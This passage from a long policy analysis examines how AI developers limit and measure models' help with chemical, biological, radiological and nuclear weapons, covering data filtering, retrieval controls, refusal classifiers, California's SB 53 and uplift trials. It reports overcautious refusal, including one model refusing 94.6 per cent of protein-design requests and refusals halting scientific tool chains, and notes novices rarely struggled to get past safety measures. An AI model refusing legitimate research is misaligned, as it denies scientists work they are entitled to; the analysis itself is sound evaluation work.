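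Filtering training data also removes knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to avoid this by training one model with separate, removable parts for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. Removing a part had much the same effect as filtering its subject from the data. A developer could keep the virology part for vetted scientists and remove it for everyone else, without training two models. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, cautioned that nobody had tested the method on the most advanced models, and that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

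### Proving that documents were removed

To show an auditor that it filtered its data, a developer could log its data sources, the classifier's version and threshold, and the number of documents removed from each source. It could also have specialists check samples of the removed and remaining text and record how often the filter was wrong. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one would provide better evidence, but few companies will train a very large model twice to do this.

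An auditor might want to see the documents a filter removed, but a file of everything it flagged would give an attacker a convenient collection. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld their dataset of filtered text as a precaution.

Companies have published much less. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they filtered, how much they removed or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), and attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. The article also quotes OpenAI's description of an open-weight model, in which the company says it filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The description doesn't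 show whether the filter was closer to the strict or the lenient column in the table.

### Documents supplied at the time of use

A model trained on filtered data can still read a document that a search tool finds or that a user pastes into the conversation.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They tested the filtered models with and without the relevant abstract, and the models answered well when they had it. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, so the result shows that the models could find an answer in a short passage, but not that they could turn a long technical paper into sound laboratory advice. Still, models are likely to make better use of supplied documents as their general reading and reasoning improve, and filtering is designed to leave those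 abilities intact.

The researchers had more success when they added a second safeguard, circuit breaking, which is extra training that disrupts how a model processes a particular subject. Models with this safeguard mostly failed to answer even when they had the abstract. But none of the defences in the study withstood a combination of attacks. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien later worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He thought aggressive filtering might work for a time but would stop working as models became more capable.

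A developer that runs its own retrieval system can control part of this risk. It can inspect the library the model searches, the query and the documents returned. It can also decide which collections to include, whether to allow open-web searches, and which users can access which material. An inventory of the library and a log of the documents returned would show what the system made available to whom. These records would be more specific than any record of a training filter, though the log could also reveal a scientist's unpublished ideas.

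Restricting retrieval harms legitimate science less than filtering training data does, because the restriction is easy to reverse. If a developer wrongly blocks a paper, it can restore access without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggested letting a model consult databases of dual-use knowledge only when it is working with trusted users. The developer would have to decide whom to trust, and a scientist outside a well-known institution might struggle to qualify.

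These controls work only inside the developer's own system. A user who already has a paper doesn't need the model to find it, so the developer can inspect only what the user supplies and the model's response.

### Declining and filtering answers

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests and run separate classifiers that check the request, the answer or both. The system might answer fully, give only general information, refuse, or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. These checks apply whatever the source of the information, including a document the user supplied. They can also take account of earlier messages, which filtering the training data cannot do. But a developer can rely on them only while the model runs on computers the developer controls.

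A developer can log which requests the system refused and why. It can also keep the results of a fixed set of test requests. The set should include ordinary research questions as well as dangerous ones, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones alone.

The effect of refusals on ordinary research varies widely between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design requests, five times each. The requests came in groups of three similar tasks, one each for a benign, a borderline and a dual-use protein. One model refused outright 0.1 per cent of the time and another 94.6 per cent. Refusals can be especially disruptive when a language model runs a chain of scientific tools, because a refusal at any step ends the process.

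Models that refused more requests were not necessarily better at recognising risk. The researchers also calculated a score that rises when a model refuses risky requests and answers benign ones, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787 out of 1, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests. Three models failed to refuse even the requests that the researchers included as ones every model should refuse.

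*RefusalBench* is a preprint from a company, and its risk labels are crude because they depend on the organism or toxin that a protein comes from, not on what the answer would let someone do. A scientist working on a treatment may ask for help designing something that binds to a toxin, so a refusal counted as correct in the test could still hinder medical research. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that companies disagree about what to refuse than that any of them refuses the right requests.

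Filtering the training data can also affect refusals, because a model trained without material on a dangerous subject may be bad at recognising questions about it. Rathi and Radford found that the effect depended on the method. After training to refuse medical questions, their token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. *Mark, Don't Erase* instead keeps hazardous sentences in the training data and puts a marker before each one, so that the model learns to recognise what it should refuse. The trained models kept 93 per cent of their original score on a broad test of knowledge. This method preserves legitimate scientific knowledge, but the dangerous knowledge also stays in the model, so a developer using it could not claim to have met TC260's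 request for exclusion.

### Public facts and California's SB 53

One objection to all these measures is that a developer cannot sensibly be responsible for facts that anyone can look up. If a library already holds a paper, removing it from a model may harm students and scientists more than it hinders a determined attacker. It is also unclear where this responsibility would end, since textbook publishers spread the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues partly agree. They note that a model that depends on a search tool to find harmful information probably adds little, because a person could use the same tool directly.

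That point is strong when the answer is on one web page, but weaker when the useful facts are scattered. Suppose a project depends on six findings spread across forty public papers from four fields. A reader has to know which fields to search, recognise the six findings and work out why two of them appear to contradict each other. A model that does this gives the reader something the papers alone did not. The word "synthesis" in NIST's definition covers this kind of help. But good teachers and review articles also gather and explain scattered facts, so this argument justifies a restriction only if the model's explanation makes a real difference to what an attacker can do.

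California has put a version of the objection into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, which must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model.

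The statute counts a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon as one kind of catastrophic risk, which is close to a definition based on capability. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The statute excludes risks from what a model tells its users if the same facts are "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, as long as that other source is not itself a foundation model.

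An analysis for the California Legislature lists the exclusion among the late amendments to the bill. The same amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

The scope of the exclusion depends mostly on the phrase "substantially similar form", which the statute does not define. A model's recitation of a published paper would normally be excluded. The explanation drawn from forty papers probably would not be, because no public source contains anything like it, although a developer could argue that only the underlying facts matter. The narrower reading of the exclusion seems better. Experts base most of their advice on published science, so if public facts were enough to exclude an answer, the statute would cover little "expert-level assistance". For the same reason, a diagnosis of why a particular experiment failed should not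 be excluded merely because the principles behind it are in a textbook.

Under the condition about foundation models, a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's drafts, by contrast, counted existing models among the resources an attacker already has. The condition is less clear when someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, since the source could be either the website or the model. The statute also does not specify whether a paywalled paper, or one available only in another language, is publicly accessible.

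The definition neither requires developers to remove public information from their training data nor forbids a stricter policy. But developers covered by the statute must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that claims to have filtered CBRN material from its data therefore has a legal reason to keep records that support the claim. It may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

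## Measuring uplift: baselines, trials and results

A developer can show that it removed thousands of documents or refused thousands of requests without knowing whether this made any attacker less likely to succeed. To find out, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who do not.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let p₀ be the share of people who complete a task with their baseline resources, and p₁ the share who complete it when they also have the model. Researchers can express uplift in two ways:

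- as a difference, p₁ − p₀, in percentage points
- as a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀

Suppose 2 per cent of people complete a task without a model and 5 per cent complete it with the model. The uplift is 3 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. If a rival's model is already on the market and has raised the baseline to 4 per cent, the uplift is only 1 point, or a factor of 1.25, although the first model is just as capable and 5 per cent of its users still succeed.

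The difference is more directly related to harm because it gives the number of extra successes, as with the novice and expert groups in the discussion of the EU code. But a ratio is probably easier to carry over from a safe test task to a harder one, where nobody would expect the same percentage-point gain. The ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero, so it cannot describe help with a weapon that nobody could make before.

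Some studies report a third figure, the odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it. At low success rates it is close to the ordinary ratio (about 2.6 in the example), but at higher rates it can be much larger. A rise from 50 to 80 per cent is a ratio of 1.6 but an odds ratio of 4, so a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for the ordinary ratio will greatly overestimate how much the model helped.

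All of these figures depend on the baseline, which neither the NIST definition nor the EU's term "significantly" specifies. CSET has pointed out that biological harm is already possible without AI, even for non-experts, so the baseline is not zero. Most trials give the comparison group ordinary internet search and no AI, so p₀ is an estimate of what people could do before chatbots.

### How many people a trial needs

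One group will usually do a little better than the other by luck, so a trial needs enough people to tell luck from a real gain. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power at a 5 per cent significance level, meaning that they accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

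n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 2 per cent against 5 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0009, or roughly 585 people per group. For 4 per cent against 5 per cent, the case with the rival model, it gives about 6,700 per group. The group size rises steeply because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

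None of the trials described below had 585 people in each group. Researchers need fewer people if they score them on a scale instead of as pass or fail, or if they choose an easier task that more people complete. Both changes make the trial a less direct measure of whether someone can succeed at a very hard task, which is what matters.

### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people build a weapon, so researchers use substitutes. These range roughly from cheap tests of the model alone to expensive laboratory trials.

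| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Put questions to the model | Whether the model knows or can work out the answers | Whether a user would ask the right question, spot a wrong answer or carry out a right one |
| Expert-graded plan | Have specialists rate a written plan | Whether the plan looks accurate and complete to someone who knows the subject | Whether the writer needed the model, or whether the plan would work |
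| Human trial on paper | Compare people with and without the model on written or computer work | Uplift in planning, analysis or finding errors | Uplift in physical work |
| Laboratory trial | Compare people with and without the model on safe practical tasks | Uplift on those tasks for that kind of person | Uplift across a whole weapons effort, or from later models |

Companies could once help to rule out danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology questions, according to a METR (2026) article by a researcher who helped to run the largest laboratory trial so far. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies have lost a cheap way to show safety. But a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous.

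### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, the best-known knowledge test in this field. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment might have failed, which makes it more relevant to capability than a test of textbook facts. Some of the answers are undocumented adjustments of the kind Sandbrink called weak tacit knowledge. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

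*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the test in which a person or model sees four to ten statements and must identify every correct one to get the question right. Someone who guessed true or false for each of five statements would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting the question right. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent without human help. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94 per cent of the experts on questions in their own specialities.

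Scores from different reports may not be comparable. Hindustan Times says the test has 322 questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, counts 279 and leaves out the 172 of them that require images. A model could do well on the remaining 107 and badly on the rest. The developer says the test measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

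The main weakness of testing a model with questions written by experts is that the score may overstate how much the model would help a novice. Experts write in technical language and include the facts that matter, so the score is close to what an expert could get out of the model. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter, and may give the model a vague description of the wrong thing.

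### Trials on paper, 2023 to 2025

The earliest evidence was weak. In the MIT classroom exercise that Sandbrink described, reported in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), three groups of three or four students questioned several chatbots. There was no comparison group, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so even their successes cannot clearly be attributed to the chatbots. The methods section calls it "a qualitative classroom exercise", but the paper also concludes that language models will make the most dangerous agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them, which is much more than an exercise of this kind could establish.

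The RAND and OpenAI studies of January 2024, which NIST relied on, had comparison groups. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well, and asked experts to judge how viable the plans were. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time. But a comparison of 15 teams could only have detected a very large effect. The models were public versions from the summer of 2023 that sometimes refused to help, so RAND was partly measuring refusals.

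OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts gained more, although discussion of language models has mostly concerned novices. With only 25 people in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

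Anthropic ran its own trials in 2025, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without Claude. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety measures. They also note that such trials had only about 8 to 10 participants. In an earlier trial that year, even the best plan written with Claude's help had mistakes that would have made it fail. A plan can therefore get a much higher score from a grader and still have almost no chance of success.

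### Novices with computers, 2026

In a larger study, Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition they could use several leading models from mid-2025, and in the other they could use only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28 per cent with models and 5 per cent without, compared with 22 per cent for experts. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to over 17 per cent with them.

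Their abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.4, which is still by far the clearest uplift in any public trial with novices.

The small number of participants is a bigger concern. Of the 57, only ten worked on the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between the two conditions over two months. Each answered many questions, which makes the estimates more precise than one would expect from ten people, but the results could still depend heavily on who those ten were. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which most novices lack.

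It is hard to tell whether the models mostly supplied information or something closer to skill. For one set of tasks, a long virology problem, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Participants with models had no advantage on these tasks, scoring 53 per cent against 58 per cent for those without. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search, which would mean that much of the models' benefit on other tasks came from finding the right source. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants and the models sometimes refused.

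Their analysis of the written answers suggests otherwise. Access to models made participants 37 percentage points more likely to correct a major error, but had no clear effect on how much independent research they did. Yet only 12 per cent of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help. People may be bad at noticing how a model helps them, or the AI systems that the researchers used to label the answers may have made mistakes. If error correction is the main benefit, removing sensitive documents would leave much of the uplift in place.

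Models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. The novices asked poor questions or overruled good answers, so they did not get the full benefit of the models. Nearly 90 per cent of those with access showed no sign of difficulty in getting past safety measures. The tasks were dual-use and came from scientific tests, so many of the requests probably looked legitimate, but a real attacker's early questions might too.

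### A trial across all four kinds of weapon

Almost all of this work concerns biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader trial by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The researchers recruited 527 people with limited scientific training, about 130 for each of the four kinds of CBRN weapon, and asked them to write plans for a fictional attacker. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model, which Amazon had not yet released and the paper does not name.

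The design separates how much the model helps people write a plan from how much it helps them improve one. One group wrote plans with the model from the start, and the researchers compared these with plans written using only internet search. Another group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. For at least one kind of weapon, the two effects went in opposite directions.

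Gupta and colleagues called uplift "material" only if the gain on some measure was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the measure's range, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met all the conditions. Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at this weakness and updated its content filters. The researchers report that the model no longer crossed the thresholds when they retested it.

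The trial also produced the clearest evidence so far that expert-level instruction does not always produce uplift. Experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69 per cent of the chemical plans and 68 per cent of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Participants may already have been able to find comparable chemical information online, or they may have been unable to use what the model told them. A developer who graded only the model's answers would have missed the difference in uplift.

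However, "no material uplift" is a weaker finding than it sounds. One measure was the experts' estimate of the chance of success, from 0 to 100 per cent, so the threshold of a tenth of the range was 10 percentage points. A hypothetical model that raised the chance of success from 2 to 5 per cent would fall well short, even though it made success 2.5 times as likely. The chemical plans did improve in some practical respects when people revised them with the tested model, but in too few to count as material uplift. Nobody carried out the plans, so every estimate of success is an expert's guess.

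### The laboratory trial

A chatbot should help most with reading and planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether that help carries over to work with real equipment. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial, bringing 153 people with little laboratory experience into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. A computer program randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models' safety classifiers were off, so refusals were less of an obstacle than in RAND's study.

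Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled part of the process of producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials to use. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. Earlier hands-on studies had involved at most ten people or covered only short tasks.

The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted about 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without.

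The detailed results are more favourable to the models. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It passed that threshold among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but this was one of many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

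Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely reading is a modest benefit, but the interval runs from some harm to a gain larger than the one in the invented example. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose it after the trial.

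Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Joe Torres, one of the senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

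### Lack of skill or bad advice

A later analysis of the conversations and notebooks gives reason to doubt many readers' conclusion that the result proved tacit knowledge stands between a novice and a working laboratory procedure. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, examined a step that people could do entirely on a computer, which was choosing the right materials and method for one of the tasks.

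The original trial counted 56 people with models as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the bench. But many had asked for both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had both a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41 per cent, up from 21 per cent under the original count.

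The higher figure may overstate the novices' ability, because the 29 who got the computer step right were probably more careful or more able than the rest and might have done better at the bench anyway. Even so, bad advice clearly held some people back, and developers can fix bad advice more easily than poor lab skills. According to the same analysis, models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers therefore expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

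*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, also of SecureBio, goes further. It argues that the simplest ways of misusing biology need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the participants without AI succeeded at cell culture, a task that the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But about 94 per cent of all participants failed to finish the core sequence despite having eight weeks, free materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which suggests that basic skills are easier to learn one at a time than to combine.

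### Why a null result does not prove safety

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of people would succeed without models and 40.4 per cent with them. About 75 people per group would have been more than enough to detect that gain. The actual success rates were so low that the trial lost most of its statistical power. The researchers calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to roughly 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

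The group with models did 1.4 percentage points worse, but a simple 95 per cent interval calculated from the counts runs from about 9 points worse to 6 points better, so the result is compatible with a real gain of 3 points. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large effect that forecasters expected, but weak evidence against a smaller one. Even a gain of a few percentage points could matter a great deal for an attack that could kill thousands.

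Other limits of the set-up could make uplift look too small. Participants could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help, as a determined attacker would. About 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify the problem. However, some limits could make uplift look too large. Participants did not have to buy equipment, obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and a model that helped them at the bench might have been little use for those tasks. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

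Results also go out of date quickly. Companies released four new leading models while the trial was running. The trial took four people more than a year and cost 1.9 million dollars, compared with an estimated 0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. A company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for such a trial. The article proposes separate trials about twice a year, which would show how far to trust the quicker tests in between. If a trial found a problem, the company could then tighten its safeguards. This works only for models the company still controls, since nobody can recall an open-weight model.

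Researchers do not appear to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models yet. The 5.2 and 6.6 per cent figures describe what novices could do with the models of summer 2025, so quoting them as evidence about current models would be a mistake.

Even a clear positive result would need interpreting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they thought laboratory skill is one obstacle among several, and that most people who acquire it do not want to hurt anyone.

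### Why novice trials say little about experts

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even people with basic university training may gain more from a model than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the output. If a model suggests the wrong material, for example, a novice may fail, while a trained biologist may notice the error at once and ask a better question that gets a good answer. OpenAI's 2024 study found weak evidence that people with more training gain more.

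Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed how much models helped with cell culture. But they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on work, so they were comparing novices whose experience differed only slightly. The Amazon trial also excluded people with medium or high skill.

Experts may gain less from AI on routine tasks because they would mostly succeed without it. The greater concern is AI help with tasks that even experts cannot yet do, but this uplift is hard to measure. If nobody succeeds without AI, the baseline is zero and uplift cannot be calculated as a ratio. Researchers also cannot safely define success, and a realistic trial would need teams of specialists who are expensive and hard to recruit. METR says such trials will be substantially harder to design and run, and that work on them should begin now.

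Until such trials exist, a finding that novices gain little cannot reassure anyone about a small group with scientific training.

### What developers have concluded for themselves

Companies make release decisions without waiting for independent trials. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This judgement reflects missing evidence of safety, so it is compatible with a trial that finds no significant uplift. Newspapers overstate it when they report it as a finding of danger.

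Anthropic has since tested experts. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) describes trials with 33 biologists who had doctorates. Those with access to models averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Graders judged none of their plans fully viable.

Whether this counts as uplift depends on what the company measures. The experts' scores rose by 27 points, or a factor of 1.7, but the number of plans that would work stayed at zero. The score is more sensitive and gives earlier warning, so it is probably the better guide for a company deciding when to strengthen its protections. It would be a misleading estimate of how many more attacks would succeed.

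In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8 per cent on a test of correcting laboratory procedures, below the human experts' 54 per cent. Leading models far outscore experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so whether a model appears to be above or below expert level can depend on which test the company chooses.

These reports are useful, especially because companies can test versions of a model that outsiders cannot use. But each company picks its own tests, participants and thresholds, and has a commercial interest in the result. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that compared developers' reports with a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests and found that none fully met it. Their own paper describes its rules more fully than most, though it also comes from a company testing its own model.

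### The case for marginal risk

In all the human trials, the comparison group had no AI. Real attackers in 2026 can already use many models, including some they can download and keep. This raises the question of whether a developer should be responsible for everything its model makes possible or only for what it adds beyond existing models.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that an open model should be judged by the risk it adds beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. They proposed that assessors first identify a specific threat, then consider the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence that the model adds to that risk. When they applied this approach to earlier research, they found too little evidence to tell how much open models added to the risk of biological weapons.

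There are good reasons to compare a new model with tools that are already available. Withholding the model does little good if an attacker can get the same help from public sources or a free model. A frightening answer from a chatbot is also weak evidence of uplift until somebody has checked what a search engine would give. The U.S. AI Safety Institute adopted similar reasoning in its second draft of AI 800-1.

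Including other models in the baseline creates a problem, because each release raises the baseline for the next. The table continues the invented example.

| | Success rate | Gain over the previous model | Gain over no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 2% | – | – |
| First model | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second model | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third model | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth model | 6% | 1 point | 4 points |

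Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds one point. If the limit were 2 points, all four models in the series would stay under it, but attackers would succeed three times as often as they did before any of the models existed.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that this confuses two decisions: whether to release the fourth model and how to respond to existing risk. If the third model is permanently available to everyone, blocking the fourth prevents only one point of risk. The three points from earlier models are a reason to regret those releases or to invest in defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but they don't make the fourth model more dangerous.

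This reply is convincing when the earlier models are open-weight and people have already downloaded them. It is much weaker when the earlier models are closed, because their developers can still add safeguards or withdraw them. Suppose two companies each offer a closed model that gives the same dangerous help. Each could argue that its model adds no risk because the other is available, and both models would stay on the market, although the companies could remove the risk by acting together. California's exclusion for public information avoids this problem because it doesn't let a developer cite another foundation model as the source.

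A trial would need about 6,700 people per group to distinguish 4 per cent from 5 per cent, and no company is likely to run one. A developer who runs a smaller trial against a rival's model will almost certainly find no significant difference, even if a real difference exists. If the baseline includes other models, a lack of evidence will therefore tend to favour release, unless the developer must show that the added risk is small.

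One alternative is to keep a fixed baseline of search without AI, as most trials have done. This captures the whole gain from AI, but the baseline becomes less realistic every year as fewer attackers search without it. Hong and colleagues had to block AI answers in search engines, and four people in their comparison group still admitted they had occasionally used AI. A developer could also reasonably object that it is being blamed for what older models already do.

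Developers could also report both gains along with the success rate. In the example with the rival model, the success rate with the new model is 5 per cent, which is a gain of 3 points over no AI and 1 point over the rival. A regulator who wanted to limit the total risk could track the success rate. That rate would still include the 2 per cent who needed no AI, so it would not show how much of the danger any one developer had caused.

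## What each definition makes a developer responsible for

How much of the danger a developer has to answer for depends partly on which document it follows. Five invented models show where the three documents lead to different answers:

- The textbook model is good at programming, but in chemistry and biology it can only repeat facts found in ordinary textbooks.
- The coaching model reveals nothing secret. It helps novices work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, and more of them succeed as a result.
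- The search model can search the open web. Its developer removed sensitive documents from the training data.
- The design tool learned from protein sequences. It proposes new proteins and cannot hold a conversation.
- The expert assistant helps trained specialists solve problems that would otherwise have stopped them. Novices gain nothing from it, because they cannot ask the right questions or use the answers.

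In this example, the design tool comes from a small specialist company. The other four are large general-purpose chatbots, all above the EU's computing threshold. Their developer has signed the EU code and also wants to follow the NIST profile and version 2.0 of the Chinese framework.

### Which models are in scope

Samwald and colleagues limited the EU code's safety chapter to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The four chatbots are assumed to qualify. The design tool almost certainly does not qualify, because it performs one narrow set of tasks. This is an inference, since the chapter does not mention specialised scientific tools.

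The limit depends on how general and powerful a model is, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A small chatbot trained specially for laboratory work might fall outside the code and still give advice as good as the coaching model's.

The American profile is less clear about whether it covers the design tool. Its definition of CBRN risk includes design capabilities, which suggests that it does, but its footnote on foundation models suggests the opposite. NIST also lets organisations decide which suggested actions are relevant to them, so the tool's developer could defend either reading.

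The Chinese framework has the broadest scope. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* describes version 2.0 as covering "AI applications across all sectors", which would include scientific research. However, the framework's entry on weapons attributes the danger to broad training data and retrieval, which are more typical of chatbots than of protein models.

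In the table, "stated" means the document's wording directly supports the answer, "inferred" means the answer is an interpretation, and "silent" means the text does not settle the matter.

| Model | Is the hazard present? | US profile | EU code | Chinese framework 2.0 | What the developer should do | Evidence that it did so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook model | Easier access, almost no uplift | Silent: depends on what "materially nefarious" means | Stated: must assess the risk. Inferred: will find it insignificant | Inferred: covers it if textbook science counts as weapons knowledge | Confirm that it adds almost nothing to a textbook | Question tests and a comparison with a search engine |
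| Coaching model | Uplift for novices | Inferred: covers it if coaching counts as information | Stated: covers it if the uplift is significant | Inferred: covers it as a capability | Measure the uplift and restrict the help if it is too great | A trial with novices and tests of the restrictions |
| Search model | Easier access; uplift unknown until tested | Inferred: covers it as easier access | Stated: must test it with its search tool | Stated: names retrieval as a cause | Control what it can find and test it with search on | Search logs and test results with and without search |
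| Design tool | Possibly, through new designs | Stated: includes design capabilities. Silent: whether the tool is in scope | Inferred: outside the code | Inferred: covers it | Assess what its designs make possible and control access | A specialist assessment and records of data and users |
| Expert assistant | Uplift for specialists | Inferred: covers help with information or design | Stated: covers it if the uplift is significant | Inferred: covers specialists who are extremists or terrorists | Test it with specialists | A trial that compares specialists with and without it |

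### Where the documents disagree

The textbook model is the least dangerous of the five, but assessing it could still take a developer a lot of work. Under the NIST profile, the developer would check the training data for CBRN information (MS-2.6-002) and find plenty, because textbooks contain it. The developer would then have to decide whether any of it is "materially nefarious". A sensible developer would record what kind of material is there, compare the model's answers with what a textbook or search engine gives, and explain why the difference does not matter.

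The EU code requires the developer to assess CBRN risk even for this model, but the assessment can be short. In recital (a), signatories recognise that they will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. It might be enough to show that the model fails questions once they go beyond a textbook.

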